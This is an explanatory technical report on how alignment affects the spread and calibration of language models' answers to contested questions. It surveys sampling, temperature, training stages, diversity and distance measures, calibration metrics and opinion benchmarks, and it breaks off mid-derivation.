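# Output diversity and calibration in aligned language models answering contested questions

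## Contested questions and how a language model answers them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these programs into assistants through further training, often called alignment. People ask the assistants all kinds of questions, including contested ones. In this report, a question is contested when informed people answer it differently, either because their values differ or because the evidence does not settle it.

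Output diversity, or spread, is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when many people ask the same contested question. Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match something outside the model, such as how often its answers are right or how many people hold each view. Researchers have claimed that alignment reduces spread and worsens calibration. These effects matter mostly because one model answers so many people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, notes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic lists the homogenization of views among the outcomes it wants to avoid.

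### From token probabilities to an answer distribution

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can receive a different answer each time. Each possible answer has a probability of being produced, and these probabilities together form the model's answer distribution for that prompt.

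*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55 percent of people choose (A) increasing the minimum wage, 20 percent (B) expanding access to education and job training, 15 percent (C) introducing a universal basic income, and 10 percent (D) lowering taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. One model might answer in those proportions, while another might answer A 99 percent of the time.

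Suppose a thousand people put the question to each model. The proportional model's answer is to raise the minimum wage in about 550 cases, expand education and training in 200, introduce a basic income in 150 and cut taxes on the wealthy in 100. The concentrated model's answer is to raise the minimum wage in about 990 cases and something else in the other ten. No single user could notice the difference, because raising the minimum wage is the most likely answer from both models. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the proportional model may be better, because a concentrated model that is an important source of information may reinforce the dominant view at the expense of the others.

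When the answer is one letter, a researcher with access to the model's internal probabilities can look up the figures for A, B, C and D. Free text is harder because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and countless wordings carry the same meaning. Researchers therefore usually sample many answers and compare them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 outputs per prompt from each of 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes every stage of training. A sample of that size is enough to tell the two imagined models apart, since the concentrated model would return A all 16 times in about 85 percent of such batches and the proportional model in about one batch in 14,000. It is too small to show whether a concentrated model gives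 the minority answers 1 percent of its probability or 0.1 percent.

What a user sees also depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If the model gives token *w* the probability p(w), sampling at temperature t uses

p(w)^(1/t) / Z

instead, where Z is the sum of p(v)^(1/t) over all tokens v, so that the new probabilities again add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Below 1 the likely tokens gain, and as t approaches 0 the software picks the likeliest token every time, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Above 1 the unlikely tokens gain. Applied to the proportional model's choice among the four letters, the formula gives these shares:

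| Answer | t = 0.6 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: minimum wage | 74% | 55% | 39% |
| B: education and training | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| C: basic income | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| D: lower taxes on the wealthy | 4% | 10% | 17% |

A model whose probabilities match the survey's shares exactly can still give the majority answer too often when sampled at a low temperature. Any measurement of spread is therefore specific to the temperature used. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6 to compare them on equal terms, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

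A higher temperature only partly spreads out a concentrated model's answers. If the model gives A 99 percent and divides the rest evenly among B, C and D, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves A with about 85 percent. A high temperature also harms longer texts, because it raises the odds of a bad token at every step and a story has hundreds of steps. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but some stories broke down into non-words and fragments of computer code.

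The multiple-choice format hides the fact that an assistant in ordinary use can put all four policies into one reply. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of how researchers treat variation in model outputs, distinguishes variety across repeated responses from the presence of several perspectives within a single response. It reports that current models tend towards the second at the expense of the first. If a model gave every user the same fair overview of the four policies, its responses would hardly vary, yet no user would see only the majority's view.

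### Four kinds of question

A narrow answer distribution is a fault for some questions but not for others. A model should give the same answer whenever it is asked for the capital of France. People dispute questions for different reasons, though, and four kinds of disputed question call for different treatment.

In a dispute about values, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, people could agree on every fact and still disagree. No further evidence would make one answer correct, so there is no truth to check a model's confidence against. Its confidence can only be compared with the range of views that people hold.

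An open empirical dispute concerns a fact that research has not yet established. One example is whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The question has an answer, at least for a given place and increase, but economists interpret the evidence differently. An honest reply expresses a degree of confidence, though nobody can yet check whether that degree was right.

A forecasting question, such as "Will the country be in recession a year from now?", resembles an open empirical dispute until the date arrives. Researchers can then compare the probabilities a model gave beforehand with what happened. This makes forecasting questions unusually useful for testing calibration on questions that were open when asked.

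Finally, part of the public disputes some facts that experts regard as settled. For example, childhood vaccines do not cause autism, but a substantial number of people believe they do. Such questions are not contested in the sense defined above, because informed people give the same answer. They matter here because a model that matched its answers to public opinion would tell some of its users something false.

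Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give widely used definitions of correct and reasonable answers in *Position*, a proposal for making AI systems represent many values. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Under that last criterion, a popular error such as the vaccine myth would count as reasonable if enough people believed it. Sorensen and colleagues discuss the danger of false balance and allow for extra restrictions imposed from above, such as safety rules. But the definition depends on those restrictions to exclude popular errors, and somebody has to decide where they apply.

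Developers already draw lines of this sort. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, tells the assistant to follow the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as the shape of the Earth, and to give context without taking a stance on moral ones, such as euthanasia. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery, which the assistant should plainly call wrong. Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives wherever empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It also wants Claude's uncertainty to follow the evidence, even where official scientific or government bodies take another position.

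The income-inequality question is partly empirical, because it depends on how far each policy would narrow the gap between rich and poor. But which policy is "best" also depends on values, such as how much growth or freedom a person would give up for more equality. The imagined survey records only which option people chose. Of the 45 percent who did not choose the minimum wage, some may doubt that it works, and others may think it works but object to it anyway.

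### What each stage of training rewards

A model's answer distribution results from its training, which begins with pretraining. The developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Predicting well means giving each continuation roughly the probability with which it occurs. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this objective therefore encourages a model to learn how a population of writers distributes its words. That population is the people whose text the developer collected, not the public as a whole.

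Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a common order of stages: supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. For the paper's largest reasoning model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

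Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on example conversations. The model learns to imitate the reply in each example by giving it high probability, and nothing in this stage compares that reply with another that might have been as good. The examples can come from people or from other language models. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned at this stage from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models.

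Preference training rewards the responses that a judge, either a person or another model, likes better. Slocum and colleagues describe its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. First, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as (the KL penalty). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes preference training as changing the probability of behaviour the model can already produce. On that account, the basic income and the tax cut are still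 possible answers from the concentrated model but have become improbable.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method over RLHF because every prompt in their training set allowed an unambiguous automatic check, which avoided the noise of a learned reward model.

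This order is conventional, but some developers depart from it. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process that puts nearly all the checkable mathematics, puzzles and code first and leaves chat and style to a final stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training entirely. A finding about "aligned models" may therefore not hold for every training recipe.

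No program can check the answer to a contested question such as which policy against inequality is best. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses RLHF to improve open-ended replies where no automatic check exists. The training pressure on a model's answer to the inequality question therefore comes mainly from the examples it learns to imitate and the judges that score its replies. Training on mathematics may still shift such answers as a side effect, but its reward does not depend on them.

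### Narrower answers and worse calibration

The claims that alignment narrows a model's answers and that it damages calibration often appear together, but they are separate. Slocum and colleagues trace both effects to the same feature of preference training but test for them separately, measuring variety in chat responses and calibration on factual multiple-choice questions.

A model's answers can be exactly as spread out as the public's but match public opinion poorly. In the running example, this happens if the model reverses the survey's shares, giving A 10 percent, B 15, C 20 and D 55.

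Narrowing can also be an improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model gave the right answer in 56 percent of single attempts and the reasoning model in 93 percent. Some of the variety lost between the two models consisted of wrong answers. These accuracy figures don't establish whether the reasoning model is well calibrated. If it assigned 99 percent probability to its answers and was right 93 percent of the time, it would be somewhat overconfident, although far more accurate than the base model.

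On a dispute about values, a model that starts out with the survey's shares and ends up answering A 99 percent of the time has lost both its spread and its match with the population. Its calibration to the truth has not suffered, because a pure question of values has no true answer. On a forecast, the same move from 55 to 99 percent would be overconfidence if the evidence supported only 55 percent. Evidence about one of these properties therefore cannot stand in for evidence about another. For example, a study which finds that a model keeps reusing one doctor's name does not show how far to trust the model's odds on a recession.

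## Measuring the spread of a model's answers

Researchers must estimate a model's answer distribution before they can measure its spread. They usually do this by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, by sampling a multiple-choice question many times, or by sampling free-text replies and grouping them by meaning. Each method has its own errors, and the same model's answers can appear narrowly spread under one method and broadly spread under another.

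### Reading the probabilities of the answer letters

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put survey questions with lettered options to nine models and looked up the log probability ℓ(a) that each model gave to letter a as its next token. They converted these figures into shares with the formula

p(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options except refusal. Many later studies use the same procedure. It needs only one pass through the model and has no sampling error.

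The formula does not show how much probability the letters had before scaling. An assistant often starts its reply with a word such as "Sure" or a caution instead of a letter. If the letters have a combined probability of 4 percent, the formula scales that up to 100 percent, and the result describes replies that the model rarely gives.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six assistant models 414 opinion questions from Santurkar and colleagues' collection and compared the most likely letter with the option chosen in the written reply. The two differed in as many as 66 percent of cases for Meta's Llama 2 7B, and in 13 percent for the 70B version, which is ten times larger. Many of the mismatches were refusals, which the smaller model gave to about half the questions. These models date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but any model that opens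 its replies with something other than a letter poses the same problem.

A sample answer in the prompt can also distort letter probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave the 70B model a template ending in "Answer: C", C became the most likely letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under a plain instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise reports that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than letter probabilities were.

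Models may also favour a particular letter or position whatever the options say. Researchers often correct for this by shuffling the options and averaging the results, but this can create spread that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose a model always picks A. Over many shuffles of the income-inequality question, each of the four policies comes first a quarter of the time, so the averaged distribution gives each policy 25 percent. The answers would look as diverse as possible even though the content of the policies had no effect on them. To rule this out, a researcher has to check whether the chosen policy changes when the order does.

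### Forced choices, free text and refusals

Researchers who cannot see a model's internal probabilities can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. Counting written replies avoids the mismatch between the probabilities of the option letters and the answers the model writes, but many replies choose none of the options.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. The prompts listed the options but did not insist on a choice. Four models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers from any model was 76 percent. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and 6 were outright refusals.

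Ten of the 12 earlier papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test used prompts meant to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues compared such forced answers with longer texts, such as a blog post on the same proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. The free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so hedging cannot explain the reversals. One of the formats must push the models towards a particular answer, but the experiment does not show which. Free text is the better guide to what users receive, because few users give models multiple-choice questions.

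Small changes in wording had similar effects. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions depending on whether the prompt asked for its "view", its "thoughts" or some other near-synonym. Röttger and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Users phrase their questions in many ways, so they can receive different answers even without random sampling. A study that uses one fixed prompt misses this variation. The variation is arbitrary, though, so it does not usefully represent a range of opinion.

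How a study treats refusals can completely change its result. Santurkar and colleagues leave them out of the answer distribution and report their rate separately, while Wang and colleagues count refusal as an answer. Suppose a model refuses the inequality question 90 percent of the time and otherwise answers in the survey's proportions. It matches the survey perfectly if refusals are left out, but hardly overlaps with it if refusal counts as a fifth answer. Both descriptions are accurate, so a study needs to report the refusal rate alongside the distribution.

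### Grouping free text by meaning

Free-text answers are closest to ordinary use, but measuring their spread requires deciding which replies count as the same answer. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two replies as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this standard, two stories with the same plot but different names are the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the judgement automatically. A program then compares each reply in turn with a random member of every existing group. The reply joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none.

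The trained judge agreed with the human labels on 79 of the 100 remaining pairs. If a judge with a similar error rate independently separated a fifth of the pairs that mean the same, it would sort ten replies with one meaning into about two groups on average. Three of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged fewer than two groups in ten replies, so their judge must make fewer errors than that on near-copies. Still, a difference of a few tenths between two low scores is weak evidence that one model's answers are more varied.

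A model's accuracy at classifying answers depends on how hard the judgement is. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to sort texts into agreement, disagreement or neither. It matched human labels on 99 percent of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's. Deciding whether an essay supports a proposition is much easier than deciding whether two pieces of advice would both be useful.

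Even a perfect judge needs a threshold for how different two answers must be to count as separate. Suppose half of the people who favour a higher minimum wage want a single large rise and half want the wage to rise with inflation. If these count as separate answers, the inequality survey has five answers, with shares of 27.5, 27.5, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If a higher minimum wage and a basic income both count as raising the incomes of the poor, it has three, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The threshold must therefore be the same for every model and for the human answers in a comparison.

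Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check whether an answer is right and identify which of the possible solutions it is. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) use puzzles of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, but contested questions don't allow such a check.

### Measures of spread

Entropy is the most common measure of how spread out a distribution is. If p(a) is the share of answer a, the entropy is

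H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

measured in nats when ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if one answer has all the probability and highest if all answers are equally likely. Taking exp(H) converts it into an effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

The survey's shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent have an entropy of about 1.17 nats, or 3.2 effective answers. The concentrated model, which gives A 99 percent, has an entropy of about 0.07 nats, or 1.07 effective answers. Splitting the minimum-wage answer in two, as above, raises the survey's effective number from 3.2 to 4.7. Merging that answer with basic income instead lowers the number from 3.2 to 2.2.

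High entropy can come from noise as well as from a range of views. Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used entropy to measure how inconsistent a model's answers were. Under their loosest instruction, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.19 when measured from its letter probabilities and 0.41 when measured from its written answers. A researcher who took the first figure as a measure of diverse opinion would be mistaking sensitivity to the order of the options for a range of views.

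A related measure is the probability that two independent answers are the same,

C = Σ p(a)².

C is 0.375 for the survey's shares and 0.98 for the concentrated model. Its inverse, 1/C, is another effective number of answers, equal to 2.7 and 1.02, respectively. The survey's figure is lower than 3.2 because squaring gives less weight to rare answers, so researchers have to state which version they use. They can estimate C without bias from a small sample by calculating the fraction of reply pairs that match, never pairing a reply with itself. Entropy computed from the observed shares tends to be too low in small samples, by about 0.1 nat for 16 draws from the survey's shares.

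*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the model's C by that of a human reference. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers repeat as often as people's do, and the concentrated model's ratio is about 2.6. Models can also vary too much. On programming problems, four assistant models had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 before any further training, so some produced a wider range of programs than human programmers did.

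Counting distinct answers seems simpler, but the count depends on the number of samples. The expected number of different answers in k draws is

Σ [1 − (1 − p(a))^k].

In ten draws, the proportional model gives 3.3 different answers on average and the concentrated model gives 1.1. In a thousand draws, the averages are 4.0 and 3.9, because even an answer with a probability of a third of a percent usually appears at least once. With that many draws, the count reflects how many answers are possible but not how likely a user is to receive each one.

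Some models give only a few different answers even when sampled many times. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, 128 puzzles about colouring the points of a network and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95 percent of pairs were identical. When they sampled 512 answers per puzzle, the number of different colourings levelled off far below the number possible. These puzzles have checkable answers, so the result may not apply to contested questions.

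A researcher can avoid sorting text into groups by measuring how similar the replies are on average. A program converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The average similarity of n replies is

S = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ sim(i, j),

where sim(i, j) is usually the cosine of the angle between embeddings i and j, and the sum covers every pair. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, C is the special case in which similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others.

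Average similarity needs no threshold, but it does not always reflect differences in substance. An essay for a higher minimum wage and one against it share most of their vocabulary and subject, so their embeddings may be close together. Measures based on shared words can make the opposite error and treat a paraphrase as a new answer. Before training their own judge, Zhang and colleagues tried three standard similarity scores and found that the results diverged from human judgement.

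### Distance from a human distribution

To find out whether a model gives the same answers as people do, researchers compare its shares p(a) with the human shares h(a). The total variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − h(a)|.

Total variation (TV) distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The concentrated model is 44 percentage points above the survey on A and 44 points below it on the other answers combined, so its TV distance is 0.44. This means 44 percent of its answers would have to change to match the survey.

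The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their average, m(a) = (p(a) + h(a))/2:

JS = √( ½ Σ p(a) log₂(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ h(a) log₂(h(a)/m(a)) ).

The Jensen-Shannon distance also runs from 0 to 1. Because it uses ratios of probabilities, it is more sensitive than TV to answers that are common on one side and almost never given on the other. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, subtract this distance from 1 to get a similarity score.

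The table shows these measures for the proportional and concentrated models, the model that reverses the survey's shares, and an even model that gives each answer 25 percent.

| Measure | Proportional | Concentrated | Reversed | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.17 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Effective answers, exp(H) | 3.2 | 1.07 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Chance that two answers match | 0.375 | 0.98 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
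| TV distance from the survey | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The reversed and proportional models have the same entropy. Their distances from the survey differ, but the concentrated and reversed models are almost equally far from it, although the concentrated model's spread is far too narrow and the reversed model has the right amount of spread but gives the most weight to the wrong answers. A study that reports only a distance therefore doesn't show which fault a model has. The even model is closer to the survey than the concentrated one despite using no information about public opinion, so it is a useful baseline.

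TV and Jensen–Shannon distances treat all wrong answers alike. Many survey questions have ordered options, however, and an answer next to the right one is a smaller error than an answer at the far end of the scale. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of answers by one option costs that share. With N ordered options,

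W = Σ |P(k) − H(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where P(k) and H(k) are the shares of the model and of people that chose one of the first k options. Santurkar and colleagues divide W by its maximum, N − 1, and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a survey question about how much priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8 percent called it a top priority, 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said it "should not be done". A model that always answers "a lower priority" has a TV distance of 0.92, and one that always answers "should not be done" has 0.96. On Santurkar and colleagues' scale, the two models score 0.51 and 0.21, which reflects the difference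 between them much better.

The same scale penalizes collapse only lightly. A model that always answers "a top priority" scores 0.79, although it gives no weight to the views of the other 46 percent of respondents. Santurkar and colleagues' scores for nine models against five ideological groups range from 0.66 to 0.82, so a score near 0.8 does not show that a model reproduces the range of opinion. The Wasserstein distance does not apply to the income-inequality question, because its answer options have no natural order.

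### Too few samples

A model that samples perfectly from the survey's shares will rarely match them exactly in a small sample. In 16 draws it cannot, because 55 percent of 16 is 8.8. Its observed shares will differ from its true probabilities by chance, and TV counts every deviation as positive, so the errors do not cancel out. With n draws, the average TV distance of a perfect sampler is roughly

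Σ √(h(a)(1 − h(a))) / √(2πn).

For the survey's shares, this gives an error of 0.16 with 16 draws, 0.11 with 30 and 0.03 with 500. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. It grows with the number of possible answers, which makes raw TV distances hard to compare between questions.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, correct for this with a measure called excess TV. They simulate a perfect sampler with the same number of draws and subtract its average TV distance from the model's. A perfect sampler therefore has an excess TV of about 0, and so would the proportional model, even if its raw TV distance after 16 draws were 0.16.

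The correction can subtract too much when a model is far from the target. The concentrated model's average TV distance in 16 draws is 0.44, the same as its true distance, because it nearly always answers A and chance adds almost nothing. Subtracting 0.16 leaves an excess of 0.28, but with 500 draws the excess would be 0.41. Excess TV is a sound test of whether a model does worse than a perfect sampler, but with few draws it understates how much worse.

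Sampling error also affects comparisons between methods. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) estimated the opinions that models attribute to particular groups. They read the letter probabilities, asked for a string of 30 simulated answers in one reply, and asked for percentages, which tests whether a model can describe a distribution. GPT-4's average TV distance was 0.55 by letter probabilities, worse than the 0.36 scored by an even distribution, and 0.28 by strings of 30. The strings did better despite sampling error, which would give even 30 perfect draws an error of 0.115 on these questions.

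Meister and colleagues conclude that letter probabilities underestimate how well models can represent a group's opinions. When a model writes 30 answers in one string, it can balance each new answer against the earlier ones. It can't do this across separate conversations, so if a thousand users each ask for a single letter, the letter probabilities still describe the spread of answers they will receive.

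### Across samples, within a reply and between models

All the measures so far compare separate replies, so a model that gives every user the same overview of all four policies has only one effective answer. Breadth within a reply needs its own measure, such as the share of reasonable answers that the reply presents. That share doesn't measure how fairly the reply treats each answer, since an overview can mention a policy only to dismiss it. Röttger and colleagues found arguments for both sides in 63 percent of invalid replies. Those replies had breadth, but a multiple-choice test discards them.

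The spread of a model's answers is also hard to compare with the spread of people's answers in a survey, because a survey usually asks each person once. The shares it reports could come from people with firm but different views or from people who are all undecided and answer differently from day to day. Repeated samples from one model could resemble either group. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) use models to simulate populations of individuals. They relate the variation within each simulated individual to the variation across the population.

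A society may use several models, so it also matters whether they give the same answers. For two models with distributions p and q, the chance that an answer from one matches an answer from the other is Σ p(a)q(a). If both give A 99 percent of the time, the chance is 0.98. If one gives A 99 percent of the time and the other gives B just as often, it is less than 0.01. In the second case, a public divided equally between the two models would receive about 2.1 effective answers, although each model provides only 1.07.

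Findings on whether different models give similar answers vary by task. Dhingra cites research on an "Artificial Hivemind", which found that independently trained models produce similar responses to open-ended prompts. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settled on different solutions to their puzzles, so two models together covered more solutions than either did alone. Which of several valid colourings a model tends to produce may be an accident of training, whereas models trained on much the same text could well tend towards the same answer to a familiar question. If so, the research on open-ended prompts is the better guide to contested questions.

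### Sources of human answers and tests of diversity

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, party and religion. They calculate the share of people who chose each answer using Pew's weights, which correct for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample.

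The questions are carefully worded and were put to large samples, so OpinionQA is a good source for studying whose views a model's answers resemble. It covers only the United States, in English, and its answer options exclude reasons and any answers the pollster did not think of. Polls also become outdated as opinion changes. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark, because an exact match with US opinion may not be desirable. OpinionQA also cannot show whether a model's confidence is justified, because measures such as expected calibration error need questions with known answers.

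Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. In one question, people had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, and 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. The Anthropic model that the researchers tested gave that answer a probability of 1.35 percent, which is lower than any mixture of the three countries' responses could produce.

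National shares don't show which groups within a country hold which view. Many of the questions have ordered options, such as degrees of agreement, but the Jensen–Shannon distance does not account for that order. Durmus and colleagues also warn that the surveys were not designed for language models, so it is uncertain what a model's answers measure.

The benchmark by Meister and colleagues tests whether a model can reproduce the opinions of a named group. It uses 100 questions on which groups disagree from each of the two collections, plus a new set about books. For the new set, 346 people each rated how likely they were to read 26 of 235 books. That gives about 38 ratings per book before the raters are divided into groups such as Democrats and Republicans, so the human shares have a sampling error about as large as that of a model's 30 draws. The main ranking uses prompts that name a group,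 in some cases with examples of its earlier answers. It measures steerability, or how well a model adopts a viewpoint on request, and a model could rank high while giving nearly every ordinary user the same answer.

*NoveltyBench* tests ordinary requests instead. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts and selected 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT, then sampled ten replies per prompt at temperature 1. The 20 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged between 1.8 and 6.7 distinct replies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest average, but some of its distinct replies were poor. A second score therefore combines variety with quality. Repeated replies add nothing to this score, and later replies count for less, on the assumption that a user asks for another reply with a probability of 0.8 each time. A model that gave the same flawless reply ten times would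 score 2.2 out of 10. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.8, behind several models with far fewer distinct replies.

Few of the 100 handwritten prompts are contested in the sense used here. They include requests to roll an imaginary die, name an African capital and tell a riddle. One of the four categories asks for opinions, such as the best car to buy. The researchers wrote the only human answers themselves, eight for each handwritten prompt. They all worked or studied at the same university, so they regard the variety of their answers as a lower bound on human variety. Eight answers are enough to show that a model varies less than a small group of colleagues, but too few to establish what share of the public would give each answer.

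## Calibration to the truth and calibration to a population

Researchers use "calibration" to mean both a match with the truth and a match with a population, and a model can have either without the other.

### Confidence and correctness

A model is calibrated to the truth if, for every level of confidence c, a share c of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

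*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, although it is often wrong.

A model's confidence can be measured from the probability of the answer's text, a number given in the reply ("I am 80 percent sure"), or behaviour such as hedging. These signals can disagree, so a study must specify which one it uses. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to a question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, a model that gives the same policy in 99 of 100 replies has a confidence of 99 percent, even if every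 reply begins with "I'm not sure, but".

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence. If bin m holds n(m) of the N answers, with accuracy acc(m) and average confidence conf(m), the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions with 90 percent confidence and gets 60 of them right. All 100 answers fall into one confidence bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If the model answers another 100 questions with 50 percent confidence and gets 50 right, the new bin has no gap between accuracy and confidence, and the ECE over all 200 questions is 0.15. The absolute value removes the sign, so the ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

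Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 95 percent confidence and are right 85 percent of the time, while the other half have 85 percent confidence and are right 95 percent of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90 percent, so its gap is zero, even though confidence is ten points too high in one half and ten points too low in the other.

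### What scoring rules reward

A model that is right on 70 percent of questions can bring its ECE to zero by reporting 70 percent confidence every time, but users then can't tell which answers to trust. Scoring rules avoid this by giving each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. A rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), on machine predictions in medicine, names squared loss and logarithmic loss as the best-known strictly proper rules.

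The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always reports 70 percent scores 0.21. Another model might report 90 percent on half the questions and 50 percent on the rest, and be right 90 percent and 50 percent of the time, respectively. It has the same accuracy and ECE of zero, but a better (lower) Brier score of 0.17. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, describes how proper scores split into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which is the loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. Both models have a calibration loss of zero, so the difference between their Brier scores is entirely refinement loss.

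The outcome in a scoring rule need not be a correct answer. It can also be the answer of a person drawn at random from a population in which a share h(a) of people give answer a. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome, so its expected value is

L = −Σ h(a) ln p(a) = −Σ h(a) ln h(a) + Σ h(a) ln(h(a)/p(a)).

The first sum on the right, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the population's answers, which the model cannot change. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's shares to the population's. It is never negative. Because ln x is at most x − 1,

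Σ h(a) ln(p(a)/h(a)) ≤ Σ (p(a) − h(a)) = 0,

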